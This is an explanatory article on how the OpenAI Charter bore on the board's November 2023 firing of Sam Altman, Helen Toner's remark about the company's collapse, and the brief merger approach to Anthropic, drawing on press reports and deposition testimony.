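# The OpenAI Charter in the November 2023 board crisis and the reported merger approach to Anthropic

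## What the Charter promised and what power the board had, 2018 to 2023

OpenAI is the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, and in 2023 a charity controlled it. On 17 November 2023 the charity's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been candid with the directors, and within five days it agreed to take him back. In announcing the firing, OpenAI (2023) described the board's responsibility as advancing the mission and preserving "the principles of its Charter", a statement from 2018. Much of the argument over what the directors could and should have done that week concerns the Charter's wording.

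### The text

OpenAI's one-page Charter states the company's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company said it would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider "our mission fulfilled if our work aids others to achieve this outcome". Greg Brockman, a co-founder, said more bluntly in a 2019 interview that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

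A director could therefore believe, without contradiction, that OpenAI had succeeded even if it had shrunk or been absorbed by another company. But the sentence requires OpenAI's work to help someone else reach the good outcome, so a collapse that merely scattered its staff among less careful firms would not qualify.

The next line, which newspapers quoted most in November 2023, is "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act for someone else's benefit, or for a stated purpose, rather than for oneself. OpenAI added that it expected to need a great deal of money, and that it would work to minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit. So when OpenAI wrote the Charter, it already foresaw that its own backers and staff might one day put pressure on it.

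The Charter's most unusual promise is the stop-and-assist clause. OpenAI was worried that late-stage AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details in "case-by-case agreements", but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

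That figure is an example, not a threshold, as OpenAI's words "typical" and "might" indicate. OpenAI did not say who would estimate the odds. Nor did it define "value-aligned", a term whose meaning two rival laboratories are likely to dispute. The clause also does not specify whether assistance means lending researchers, handing over computing power, or giving up independence altogether.

The word "merger" does not appear in the Charter. A year later, in a post announcing its new for-profit arm, OpenAI (2019) cited the Charter when stating its willingness "to merge with a value-aligned organization", even if investors got little or nothing as a result. The post did not repeat the two-year trigger. Anyone who saw a merger in 2023 as an application of the Charter could therefore point to OpenAI's own interpretation.

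An executive who wanted to keep the company large and fast could also quote the Charter, which says that to be effective, OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, quotes that sentence directly after the mission in its account of the founding.

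### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., funded by donations. By 2019 its directors had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power they wanted, and they moved the operating business and most of the staff into a for-profit company under the nonprofit. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024) describes how the nonprofit's board controlled every entity below it. The nonprofit owned a management company, OpenAI GP LLC, which was the general partner of OpenAI LP, the partnership in which employees and outside investors held their interests. OpenAI GP LLC also managed another company, owned mostly by the partnership and partly by Microsoft.

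OpenAI negotiated a cap on returns with each investor, set as a multiple of the sum invested, and anything above the cap went to the charity. The multiple for the first round was 100, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples later. A cap of 100 times the investment hardly matters unless the company becomes extremely valuable, but OpenAI had that case in mind. If it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff.

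OpenAI warned every investor that it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". It also told them that they might lose everything, and that its duty to the mission and to the Charter's principles came before any obligation to make a profit. Fried and Reiter (2026) reproduce the warning in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*.

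Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion on these terms. Fried and Reiter put its holding at 49 percent of the operating company. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes a right to as much as half of OpenAI's financial returns until Microsoft had recovered a certain portion of its investment, rather than ordinary equity. Microsoft had no board seat on either account. The board also had the power to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft's rights to the technology stopped at that point.

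Fan and Nguyen explain that venture investors in a typical startup insist on board seats and use them to influence decisions such as the hiring and firing of senior managers. OpenAI's investors had no such means of influence. As Fried and Reiter read the charity's certificate of incorporation, the charity's directors were also its only members, and only members could elect or remove a director. Karen Brenner, a specialist in law and business, told Fortune (2023) that such a board "can essentially take decisions unilaterally". It could dismiss the chief executive and vote him off the board without asking investors.

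### Six directors

Six people held this power at the start of November 2023. Altman, Brockman (the president and board chair) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked at OpenAI. The three outside members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

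The board was larger in March 2019, when OpenAI listed eight directors, including the investor Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Holden Karnofsky. Those three had left by the time of the crisis. The Lifeboat Foundation's *These Are The People That Fired OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, a repost of a November 2023 news article, reports that Hoffman, Zilis and Will Hurd, who had joined later, all left during 2023. In the article, one venture capitalist complained that the board lacked much traditional governance after Hoffman left.

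The departures changed the board's voting balance as well as its experience. Outsiders had held six of the nine seats, when a majority was five. Afterward they held three of six, and a majority was four, so they needed the vote of one insider to prevail.

OpenAI often said that most of its directors were independent. Rose Chan Loui, a nonprofit lawyer at UCLA, told the newsletter Obsolete in April 2025 that OpenAI's test of independence since 2019 had been whether a director held equity in the company. Altman counted as independent because he held none directly. If independence instead means not working for the company, only half of the November 2023 board was independent.

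In 2019 OpenAI also limited directors' financial conflicts of interest. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes at any one time, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. But the chief executive still sat on the board responsible for supervising him.

### Three documents of unequal force

The charity's highest authority was its certificate of incorporation, the document that creates a Delaware corporation and fixes its purpose. The wording changed over time. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz quote a version about developing and distributing AI technology for the public's benefit, with open-source release "when applicable". Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter by law professors, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees, cites an amended certificate filed in April 2020, in which the purpose is "to ensure that artificial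 general intelligence benefits all of humanity" and not "the private gain of any person". By 2023, then, the charity was legally bound to a purpose that closely matched the Charter's mission sentence but did not include its stop-and-assist clause.

Directors' duties under the certificate depend on Delaware case law. In the leading case, *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the state's supreme court held that those who control a charity with a limited purpose "have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". The two parts of that duty can conflict. OpenAI's lawyers told California in 2025 that the charity's assets consisted mainly of its stakes in the for-profit company. A director prepared to let the company fail for the sake of the mission would have had a good argument that this advanced the charity's goals, but would have had to explain how it was consistent with protecting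 the charity's assets.

The for-profit company's operating agreement, a contract, sat below the certificate. A follow-up letter from Not for Private Gain quotes it as saying that the company's duty to the mission and to the Charter's principles is to "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". This agreement did give the Charter legal weight, because investors had agreed in advance to come second to it. When asked in 2019 why OpenAI had not simply become a public benefit corporation (a for-profit whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests), Brockman answered that it needed custom rules and listed "Fiduciary duty to the charter" first. The agreement protected directors who followed the Charter from investors who objected, but it gave the public no obvious way to make directors follow it, because a contract is ordinarily for its parties to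 enforce.

The Charter was a published statement, and the phrase "fiduciary duty to humanity" is looser than the law. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz define the directors' duties more narrowly, as owed to the nonprofit entity in light of its charitable purposes. The law firm Foley & Lardner suggested that OpenAI's strong public statements may have complicated the board's exercise of its duty of loyalty when it decided to fire Altman.

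The difference rarely matters in practice, since the charity exists to benefit humanity anyway, but it does matter for the stop-and-assist clause. A director who wanted to invoke that clause could not rely on the Charter alone. They would have had to argue from the certificate that helping a rival was the better way to make AGI go well for everyone. The certificate allowed that argument, but it was a matter of judgment, and another director could in good faith reach the opposite conclusion from the same text.

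### Who could hold the directors to it

Humanity cannot sue to protect its own interests, which is an old problem in charity law. The people a charity is meant to help are often too many or too scattered to go to court, so a state attorney general usually acts for them. *Oberly* gives that responsibility to Delaware's attorney general, and OpenAI, Inc. is a Delaware corporation. California's attorney general also has authority, as the main supervisor of charitable assets held in California.

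These officials have the most power when a charity tries to change its purpose. ProMarket writes that the board then needs a court's permission, with the attorney general as a "necessary party". The court first asks whether the old purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification*. This demanding test protects the purpose in the certificate, but not every promise a charity publishes about how it will pursue that purpose.

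Enforcement is rare. Hwang and Lund point out in *Nonprofit Enterprise* (2025) that nonprofits have no shareholders to watch their managers, attorneys general are limited in what they can do, and the IRS looks mainly at whether an organization still qualifies for its tax exemption. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz add that regulators' budgets are depleted.

When an attorney general does step in, the effect can be large. In 2002 the trust that controls the Hershey chocolate company had a $12.5 billion offer for its stake, at a 42 percent premium for shareholders. Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to stop the sale, a court found that even that premium could not make up for the loss of control, and the trust called off the sale. But a regulator has time to prepare a case during an auction, and not when a board suddenly dismisses a chief executive.

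Donors have a weaker claim. Elon Musk, a co-founder who gave about $44 million and left the board in 2018, sued, arguing that his gifts were conditional on OpenAI remaining a nonprofit. In May 2025 the parties were still litigating whether those gifts had created an enforceable charitable trust. By then California had refused to make Musk a "relator", a private person whom the attorney general allows to sue on the state's behalf. Michael Dorff, a law professor at UCLA, told Obsolete that he saw only two ways to enforce the mission: Musk's lawsuit or action by one of the two attorneys general.

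Neither could work in a matter of days. In November 2023 only the directors could apply the Charter immediately, and they answered only to each other. Fried and Reiter call people in this position "agents without principals". Critics usually say such boards will give way to investors and do too little for the mission. Fried and Reiter argue that they may also do too much, harming both investors and the mission, because nobody can replace the directors and nothing rewards them for getting the mission right.

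## The firing of Sam Altman and Helen Toner's remark, 17 and 18 November 2023

Four of the six directors, the smallest possible majority, used this power on 16 November 2023. Field reports in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* that D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. OpenAI announced the decision the next day, saying that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples.

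On Sunday the directors called the firing "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI", and wrote that Altman's behavior and lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. The directors' job was to keep the company to its mission, but they did not run it, and they depended on the chief executive for much of what they knew. If they could not believe him, they could not do that job, even if he had not yet done anything dangerous.

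McCauley made a similar point in sworn pretrial testimony that the jury in Musk's lawsuit watched in May 2026. She had been "cautiously optimistic" about the nonprofit structure when she joined the board, but thought it depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

Nobody outside can judge such a reason without examples, and the directors kept theirs private. Much of the evidence became public only in January 2026, when the court file opened. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) describes thousands of pages, including partial depositions of Altman, Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley.

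### Sutskever's memo

The largest piece of evidence against Altman was a 52-page memo by Sutskever. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* of 1 October 2025, he had been discussing Altman with the three independent directors when one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots. On the memo's first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the right response was to fire Altman.

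Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he feared it would leak. He did not tell Altman about the discussions because he felt Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear". He also wrote a separate memo criticizing Brockman.

Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, went through the memo with Sutskever and kept asking whether he had checked its contents with anyone else, which he had not. For example, he had written that Altman lost an earlier job running the startup accelerator Y Combinator because of similar behavior. He had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, but he never asked Lightcap about it. He had also suggested people the directors might want to interview, but he could not recall the directors discussing whether to do so. When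 asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He had "fully believed" Murati. By 2025 he thought secondhand knowledge should be "an invitation for further investigation".

He was also imprecise in accusing Altman of lying. When Eddy asked what the lie had been in one episode, he replied that Altman had told him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run. Elsewhere in the memo, he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting the demands of Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. That complaint is about indecision rather than lying, though a board would still want to hear it.

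This was a poor way to build a case for dismissing a chief executive, but that does not make the case false, and Murati has since testified on some points herself. One section of the memo concerned GPT-4 Turbo and the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed models before release. Sutskever admitted that he knew of this only through Murati. She has since described under oath what appears to be the same episode. AInauten's *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* reports her testimony that Altman had falsely told her that the legal department saw no need for a new model to go through that review.

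Murati had also complained to Altman directly. Field describes a September 2022 document in which she told him that "constant panic" around projects and people was producing chaos. In her deposition she stood by her criticisms, but called them "completely management related".

Murati, the directors' main source, supports a good part of the memo but not how they acted on it. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, by Robertson, Lopatto and Field, reports her view that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Sutskever himself testified that the process was rushed, which he attributed to the directors' inexperience in board matters.

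Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* that Altman told the jury he disagreed with the testimony portraying him as dishonest.

### What the directors had found for themselves

The independent directors had grievances that did not come from Sutskever. Toner listed several in a podcast in May 2024. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes her as saying that Altman had withheld information for years and in some cases lied outright. The board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified in 2026 that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about this. Zilis had ties to Musk, and his lawyers represented her, but her account agrees with Toner's on this point.

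Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey described more incidents in a 2025 book, *The Optimist*. In winter 2022 Altman told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's account, Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Around the same time Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025) adds that neither Altman nor Brockman mentioned this in a six-hour board meeting, and that an independent director heard about it afterward in a hallway.

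The directors also discovered that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million venture fund. One of them first heard something about it at a dinner party in summer 2023. Executives explained the arrangement as a temporary tax measure, and later as the quicker way to set up the fund. Altman took no fees or share of the profits, so the complaint was mainly that the board had to find out by accident.

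The GPT-4 approvals are the most serious item on this list, because Altman made a specific statement to the board and the paperwork Toner requested did not match it. In the other incidents he mostly failed to mention something, and people can disagree about how much a chief executive has to volunteer.

In her deposition, McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and the worries that senior leaders were bringing to the board. She also described "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from Altman's behavior. Toner gave the court similar testimony, saying that there was "no one single cause".

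### Toner's October 2023 paper

A quarrel over an academic paper escalated existing tensions into a crisis. Toner and her co-authors published *Decoding Intentions* in October 2023. According to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*, the offending passages criticized the hype that ChatGPT had set off and praised Anthropic for delaying the release of its chatbot, Claude, to avoid adding to it.

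Altman was angry. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI at the time, and he thought a director's criticism could do damage. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight", he wrote in an email seen by the New York Times and quoted in Al-Sibai's *OpenAI's Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman*. Toner defended the paper as academic work. But Sutskever testified that he had found it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and that at one point he had supported asking her to leave the board.

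The directors cared more about what Altman did next than about the paper. Toner says he lied to other board members to get her removed. The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, also reported that he had misled directors in one-on-one conversations.

The timing suggests that Toner did not fire Altman only to save her own seat. By her account, the directors were already seriously discussing his dismissal. Sutskever had been considering it for at least a year, and had waited until the departures of 2023 left a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam". But the quarrel did give the directors a reason to hurry, because they would no longer have had four votes to dismiss Altman if a friend of his had taken Toner's place.

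### Distrust, and no emergency

In November 2023 many people guessed that the directors had seen some frightening technical advance. Toner has repeatedly denied this. In December 2023 she told the Wall Street Journal that the firing was about a lack of trust, not AI safety, and she wrote on X that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). Emmett Shear, who replaced Murati as interim chief executive that Sunday, wrote that he had checked the board's reasons before accepting the job, and that it had not acted over "any specific disagreement on safety".

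The directors also did not invoke the stop-and-assist clause. Their explanations for the firing were not about how close any rival was to AGI.

Still, trust and safety are hard to separate here, since the directors felt misled about several safety reviews. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing just as the stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher". David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model without review and falsely telling others that it needed none, even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was Musk's paid expert, at $1,500 an hour, and he was assuming that Musk's lawyers would prove the facts, but the principle seems right. The directors had no evidence of imminent danger, or at least have never described any, but they worried that they might not hear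 of danger if it did come.

### The remark and its versions

Over the weekend OpenAI's executives pressed the board to reverse its decision. Fortune (2023) relayed reports that Murati was among those pushing for Altman's return, and that she and several colleagues wanted the directors to resign. The Wall Street Journal reported that week that during these exchanges Altman's old executive team told the directors their actions could cause the company to collapse, and Toner replied, "That would actually be consistent with the mission."

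Sutskever gave the only sworn account quoted here, on page 304 of his deposition transcript. He recalled a meeting at which the executive team warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered "something to the effect of that it is consistent", he testified. He added, "I think she said it even more directly than that." He gave no date for the meeting.

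Sutskever's testimony needs some care because Eddy, OpenAI's lawyer, had put the substance of the remark into her question before he described it. He also still had a financial interest in the company. Heath notes that Sutskever held $4 billion in vested shares when the board fired Altman, and Sutskever thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. But he had voted with Toner, and she has never disowned the remark.

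Toner described a different provocation in her interview with the Journal. In Robison's summary, an unnamed OpenAI lawyer told her that the firing might lead to the company's downfall and that she would breach her fiduciary duties by not resigning immediately. Toner called this an intimidation tactic. The Decoder presents her remark as a reply to the lawyer. Both accounts can be true if the lawyer spoke at the executives' meeting, or if Toner made the point more than once. However, Robison mentions the lawyer alongside the staff's mass threat to quit, which came at the end of the weekend, so these may have been separate conversations.

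The versions also differ in strength. Robison writes that Toner insisted OpenAI's self-destruction "might" fit the mission. The Journal's November report uses "would", and Sutskever remembered an even blunter remark. Al-Sibai makes the strongest claim, retelling the New York Times's reporting to mean that Toner thought destruction *more* consistent with the mission than Altman's return. That turns a claim about what the mission permits into a preference, and neither Sutskever's testimony nor Toner's interview supports it. The nearest thing to support is a text that Murati sent Altman in the early hours of Monday, at the end of a very bad night, but it described the whole board rather than Toner in particular. Murati wrote that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and only did not want Altman's "hand on agi".

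Some later writers have connected the remark to the weekend's merger talks with Anthropic. *Disappearing Emails*, by ppb1701, for instance, presents Toner as arguing that dissolving OpenAI "into its main competitor" could be consistent with the mission. This conflates two conversations. Sutskever described the remark as a reply to executives who feared that the company would fall apart without Altman. Eddy turned to Anthropic five transcript pages later, after a long series of questions about the memo, and Sutskever then described a separate call among the directors. Toner may well have thought that a merger would serve the mission, but she was not talking about a merger when she made the remark.

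### Would the directors have breached their duties?

OpenAI's directors sat on the board of a charity, so the lawyer's warning carried less weight than it would have at an ordinary company, where directors who knowingly destroy the business must answer to shareholders. Schizer testified that directors of a nonprofit owe it care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission, that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is among their most important responsibilities, and that they may dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. Today in the Markets carried a report that one question for investors considering a lawsuit that week was how to sue a board whose duty was to humanity and not to them.

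The lawyer's argument had some basis, since the directors also had to protect the charity's assets, chiefly its stake in the company. A complaint that they had breached their duty of care might have been stronger, given how little they had checked. But neither complaint shows that Toner had to resign immediately. If a risk of collapse were enough to put directors in breach, a board could never fire a chief executive with a loyal enough staff, and would have very little power to supervise him.

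### Testing the argument

Toner and the executives agreed that the directors' duty was to the mission, and the executives had themselves appealed to that duty. If they were right, the company is a means to the mission and could stop serving it. According to The Decoder, Toner's view was that the for-profit arm was not "by definition" necessary for the nonprofit to succeed. If the company were about to release something catastrophic, and the directors could prevent it only by letting the company collapse, it would be strange to say that a charity for the benefit of humanity had to save the company. Sutskever accepted that there could be "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission, but he testified that "at that point in time" his answer was "definitely 'No'".

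The argument shows that losing the company could serve the mission, but not that losing it in November 2023 would have done so. That depends on what would have taken OpenAI's place, and its researchers would still have known how to build models. Microsoft was soon offering to hire all of them. No charity would have controlled a laboratory inside Microsoft, and the board's power to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI would have been of little use there. Others might have gone to rivals. On Monday Murati urged Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to show support publicly so that they would not lose researchers "to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk. In either case much the same work would have continued, and the directors could no longer have stopped it.

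In Toner's defence, Microsoft probably made its offer after her remark. The control that the charity stood to lose was also worth less than it looked on paper if the directors could not believe what the chief executive told them. The ethicist Skeet argued in *OpenAI's Board Might Have Been Dysfunctional–but They Made the Right Choice* that a board is obliged to see its mission fulfilled even when this makes for a poor pitch to investors. This argument supports the directors' right to fire Altman more strongly than it supports accepting the company's collapse, because a mission can also fail if nobody is left to carry it out.

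Toner's best reply is that she was not trying to destroy the company. "Our goal in firing Sam was to strengthen OpenAI", she told the Journal. On this view, the executives were wrong to assume that OpenAI could not survive without Altman. *Helen Toner explains why Sam Altman was fired* reports her complaint that employees heard of only two possible outcomes, Altman's return or the company's destruction, and naturally chose to keep their company.

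The executives could also help to bring about or prevent what they were predicting. Toner testified that Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner thought that Murati in particular could have made the decision stick by telling her team how much her own concerns had contributed to it.

The danger was real, even though that criticism of the executives is fair. Murati testified that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", and a director has to consider what people are likely to do, including people who ought to behave better. Within days, Sutskever signed a letter calling for Altman's return, and he told the court in 2026 that he had done so to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

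## The approach to Anthropic, 18 to 20 November 2023

While OpenAI's executives pressed for Altman's return, the directors were looking for a replacement and considered Dario Amodei, among others. Amodei had left OpenAI in late 2020 with his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues to found Anthropic, where he was chief executive. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, competed with ChatGPT.

### The first reports

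Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information first reported the approach on Monday, 20 November, in *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger*. A person with direct knowledge told her that the board had approached Amodei about merging the two companies, as part of an effort to persuade him to become OpenAI's chief executive. Amodei quickly turned down the job because of his position at Anthropic. Palazzolo wrote that it was unclear whether the merger proposal had led to serious discussion.

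Reuters then reported, citing two sources of its own who had been briefed on the matter, that Amodei had declined both the job and the merger (Dastin and Dugar, *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger*). OpenAI declined to comment, and D'Angelo did not immediately respond.

In a follow-up newsletter for The Information, *Anthropic Goes It Alone*, Palazzolo counted four people the board was known to have approached about the job. The others were Nat Friedman, a former head of the software site GitHub; Alex Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI; and Emmett Shear, who took the interim post. She wrote that the merger idea "didn't get very far".

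### Sutskever's account

The first sworn account of the talks came almost two years later, on pages 309 and 310 of the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. Eddy asked whether any director had heard from Anthropic that month. Sutskever answered that he had heard speculation but nothing definitive, though he did know of a merger proposal. He could not say whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her, but he said "they reached out" with a proposal that Anthropic merge with OpenAI and take charge of it.

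The sentence is poor evidence that the idea was Anthropic's. "They" seems to refer to Anthropic, but Sutskever had just said that he did not know who contacted whom.

Sutskever learned of the proposal when Toner told the other directors about it on a call. A call with Anthropic's leaders followed. Sutskever remembered that Dario and Daniela Amodei took part, along with at least one other person whom he could not name. Anthropic's leaders expressed "excitement" and raised practical obstacles. Sutskever recalled that these obstacles ended the matter, but he did not know what they were. The discussions lasted "extremely briefly".

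Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. When Eddy asked why, he said, "I just didn't want to." The other directors were "a lot more supportive", he testified, or at least "none were unsupportive". He thought Toner was the most supportive, but could not definitely remember anyone advocating the merger.

Sutskever had personal reasons to dislike a merger with Anthropic. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin reported in a 2026 Wall Street Journal article, republished by To Vima, that Amodei had agreed to stay at OpenAI in 2018 only if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. Sutskever also testified that he thought Amodei's later demands, which included running all of OpenAI's research, were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright. A merger that put Amodei in charge would have given him authority over Sutskever. Sutskever's memory may still be right, but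 he may have mistaken his colleagues' willingness to listen for support.

### Toner's account

Toner disputed Sutskever's testimony on social media soon after it became public. In the post, which Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* reproduces, she wrote that she "wasn't the one" who made the call with Anthropic happen. She also disagreed with his recollection that the other directors had supported a merger.

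In May 2026, lawyers played Toner's deposition to the jury in Musk's lawsuit. Field and Lopatto (2026), covering the trial live for The Verge, reported that the board had discussed both merging with Anthropic and appointing Amodei chief executive of OpenAI. Toner testified that she thought it was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". Their short summary leaves it unclear whether "it" was the merger, the appointment, or the two together.

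Her testimony is compatible with her earlier denial, because a director can think an option is worth considering without supporting it, particularly when the alternatives are bad. Sutskever's wording is also consistent with this, since "a lot more supportive" compares the others with himself, and he was very unhappy. The remaining disagreement is about how receptive the other directors were, which two people on the same call could easily remember differently.

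The other participants have added little. The excerpts from McCauley's deposition in Heath (2026), *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*, cover the reasons for the firing and her doubts about a later director, but not Anthropic. None of the articles about the talks quotes Amodei or D'Angelo on them. Reuters returned to the subject in June 2026 in an article carried by Daily Sabah, *Anthropic vs OpenAI long running feud shaping the future of AI*. It says the directors "briefly spoke" with Amodei about merging the two laboratories under his leadership. Both companies declined to comment on the rivalry between their chief executives.

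### What remains in dispute

The accounts agree that the directors and Anthropic discussed a merger in the days after the firing, that Amodei would have led the combined company, and that nothing came of the talks. They differ on, or omit, how the talks began and what they were for.

Both press reports from 2023 say the board contacted Amodei first. Their sources are anonymous, and someone at Anthropic would have had an obvious reason to present the merger as OpenAI's idea. Toner denied arranging the call but did not say who did. If both she and Sutskever are right, she told the other directors about a contact that someone else had made or was arranging. That person could have been D'Angelo, McCauley, a go-between or someone at Anthropic.

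The date is less uncertain. Sutskever first said the approach came on Saturday, 18 November, then "either on Saturday or on Sunday", and ruled out Monday. The press reports place it after Friday's firing without naming a day. Sutskever's dates fit well with a search for a chief executive that weekend, since the board hired Shear on Sunday.

The reports also give different impressions of Anthropic's reaction. Reuters reported that Amodei declined, while Sutskever remembered excitement followed by obstacles. Both may be accurate, because people often decline a proposal by calling it attractive but impractical. Or Anthropic's leaders may have been tempted, then changed their minds after considering the difficulties.

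Whether the merger was a goal in itself or a way to recruit Amodei matters more for the Charter. Palazzolo's source described it as a way to recruit him. Sutskever mentioned the merger and the change of leadership together, and did not say which one the directors cared about. The Information's article on his testimony, *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks*, said only that a deal would "potentially" have put Amodei in charge.

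Amodei's reported reason for refusing the job favors the recruitment explanation. If he would not leave Anthropic to run OpenAI, a merger was the obvious way for him to run both. However, nobody has testified that the merger came up after he refused the job.

It seems unlikely that the directors fired Altman in order to merge with Anthropic. They needed Sutskever's vote to fire him, but Sutskever did not want the merger and learned about it only after the firing. The other three directors could have hidden such a plan from him, but no testimony suggests that they did. Making Murati interim chief executive would also have been an odd first step toward a merger.

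### How close the companies came

ppb1701 writes that OpenAI "came within days of merging with Anthropic". Marketing AI Institute likewise introduces the deposition as showing "just how close" the company came. The testimony does not support either statement. Sutskever described one call among the directors and one with Anthropic, and he mentioned no price, draft agreement or vote. The directors discussed a merger during a crisis that lasted days, which is very different from being days away from completing one.

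Marketing AI Institute goes beyond the transcript in two other places. It says Sutskever identified Toner as the person who suggested the merger, but he said only that she seemed the most supportive. It also suggests the practical obstacles probably concerned the companies' agreements with investors. That is a sensible guess, but Sutskever testified that he did not know.

A merger would have required the consent or cooperation of many people whom the directors had barely consulted, if at all.

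With Altman and Brockman off OpenAI's board, four directors remained, and the other three could outvote Sutskever. The remaining steps in a merger would have been harder. Anthropic's directors and shareholders would have had to agree, and the two sides would have had to value both companies and decide whether OpenAI's charity would control the combined business. If the charity gave up control, its directors would have had to show that they had protected its assets, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the deal.

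Microsoft's contractual rights would have been harder to deal with. Heath quotes a filing by Musk's lawyers that describes the 2023 terms. Microsoft was to receive 49 percent of OpenAI's profits and the charity 2 percent, until outside investors had collected total returns that the filing valued at $261 billion. Microsoft also had rights to all technology OpenAI developed before or during the agreement, except AGI.

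Those terms would have made a merger awkward for Anthropic's investors, who included Google and Amazon. If Anthropic's researchers had started building models inside OpenAI, Microsoft could have claimed rights to their work, and Google and Amazon would then have been financing technology for a competitor. Field and Lopatto report that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the jury that Google had been Microsoft's biggest competitor in AI before the OpenAI partnership. Microsoft, Google and Amazon would probably all have wanted to renegotiate.

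The filing's description of the terms mentions no right for Microsoft to veto a merger, but Microsoft could have made a merger worthless by hiring OpenAI's staff. Nadella testified that he wanted to "hang onto the band that created all this technology, one way or the other". While Microsoft was considering this, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimated that paying employees for their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's. A merged company would have had to persuade the same employees to stay, and three people familiar with the events told Reuters that news of the merger proposal infuriated many of them.

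Competition law would also have delayed a merger. American companies generally have to notify the government of a large merger and then wait, usually for thirty days, before completing it. Two leading chatbot developers could have expected a longer review. Even if everyone had agreed on Saturday night, the companies could hardly have merged within the week.

### The questions about Toner's connections

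OpenAI's lawyers used the deposition to suggest that Toner was too close to people around Anthropic. Eddy asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, and that of Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. Eddy then turned to Toner's October 2023 paper, which had praised Anthropic. Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's tie to Open Philanthropy and believed that Karnofsky had been associated with Anthropic "at least at some point".

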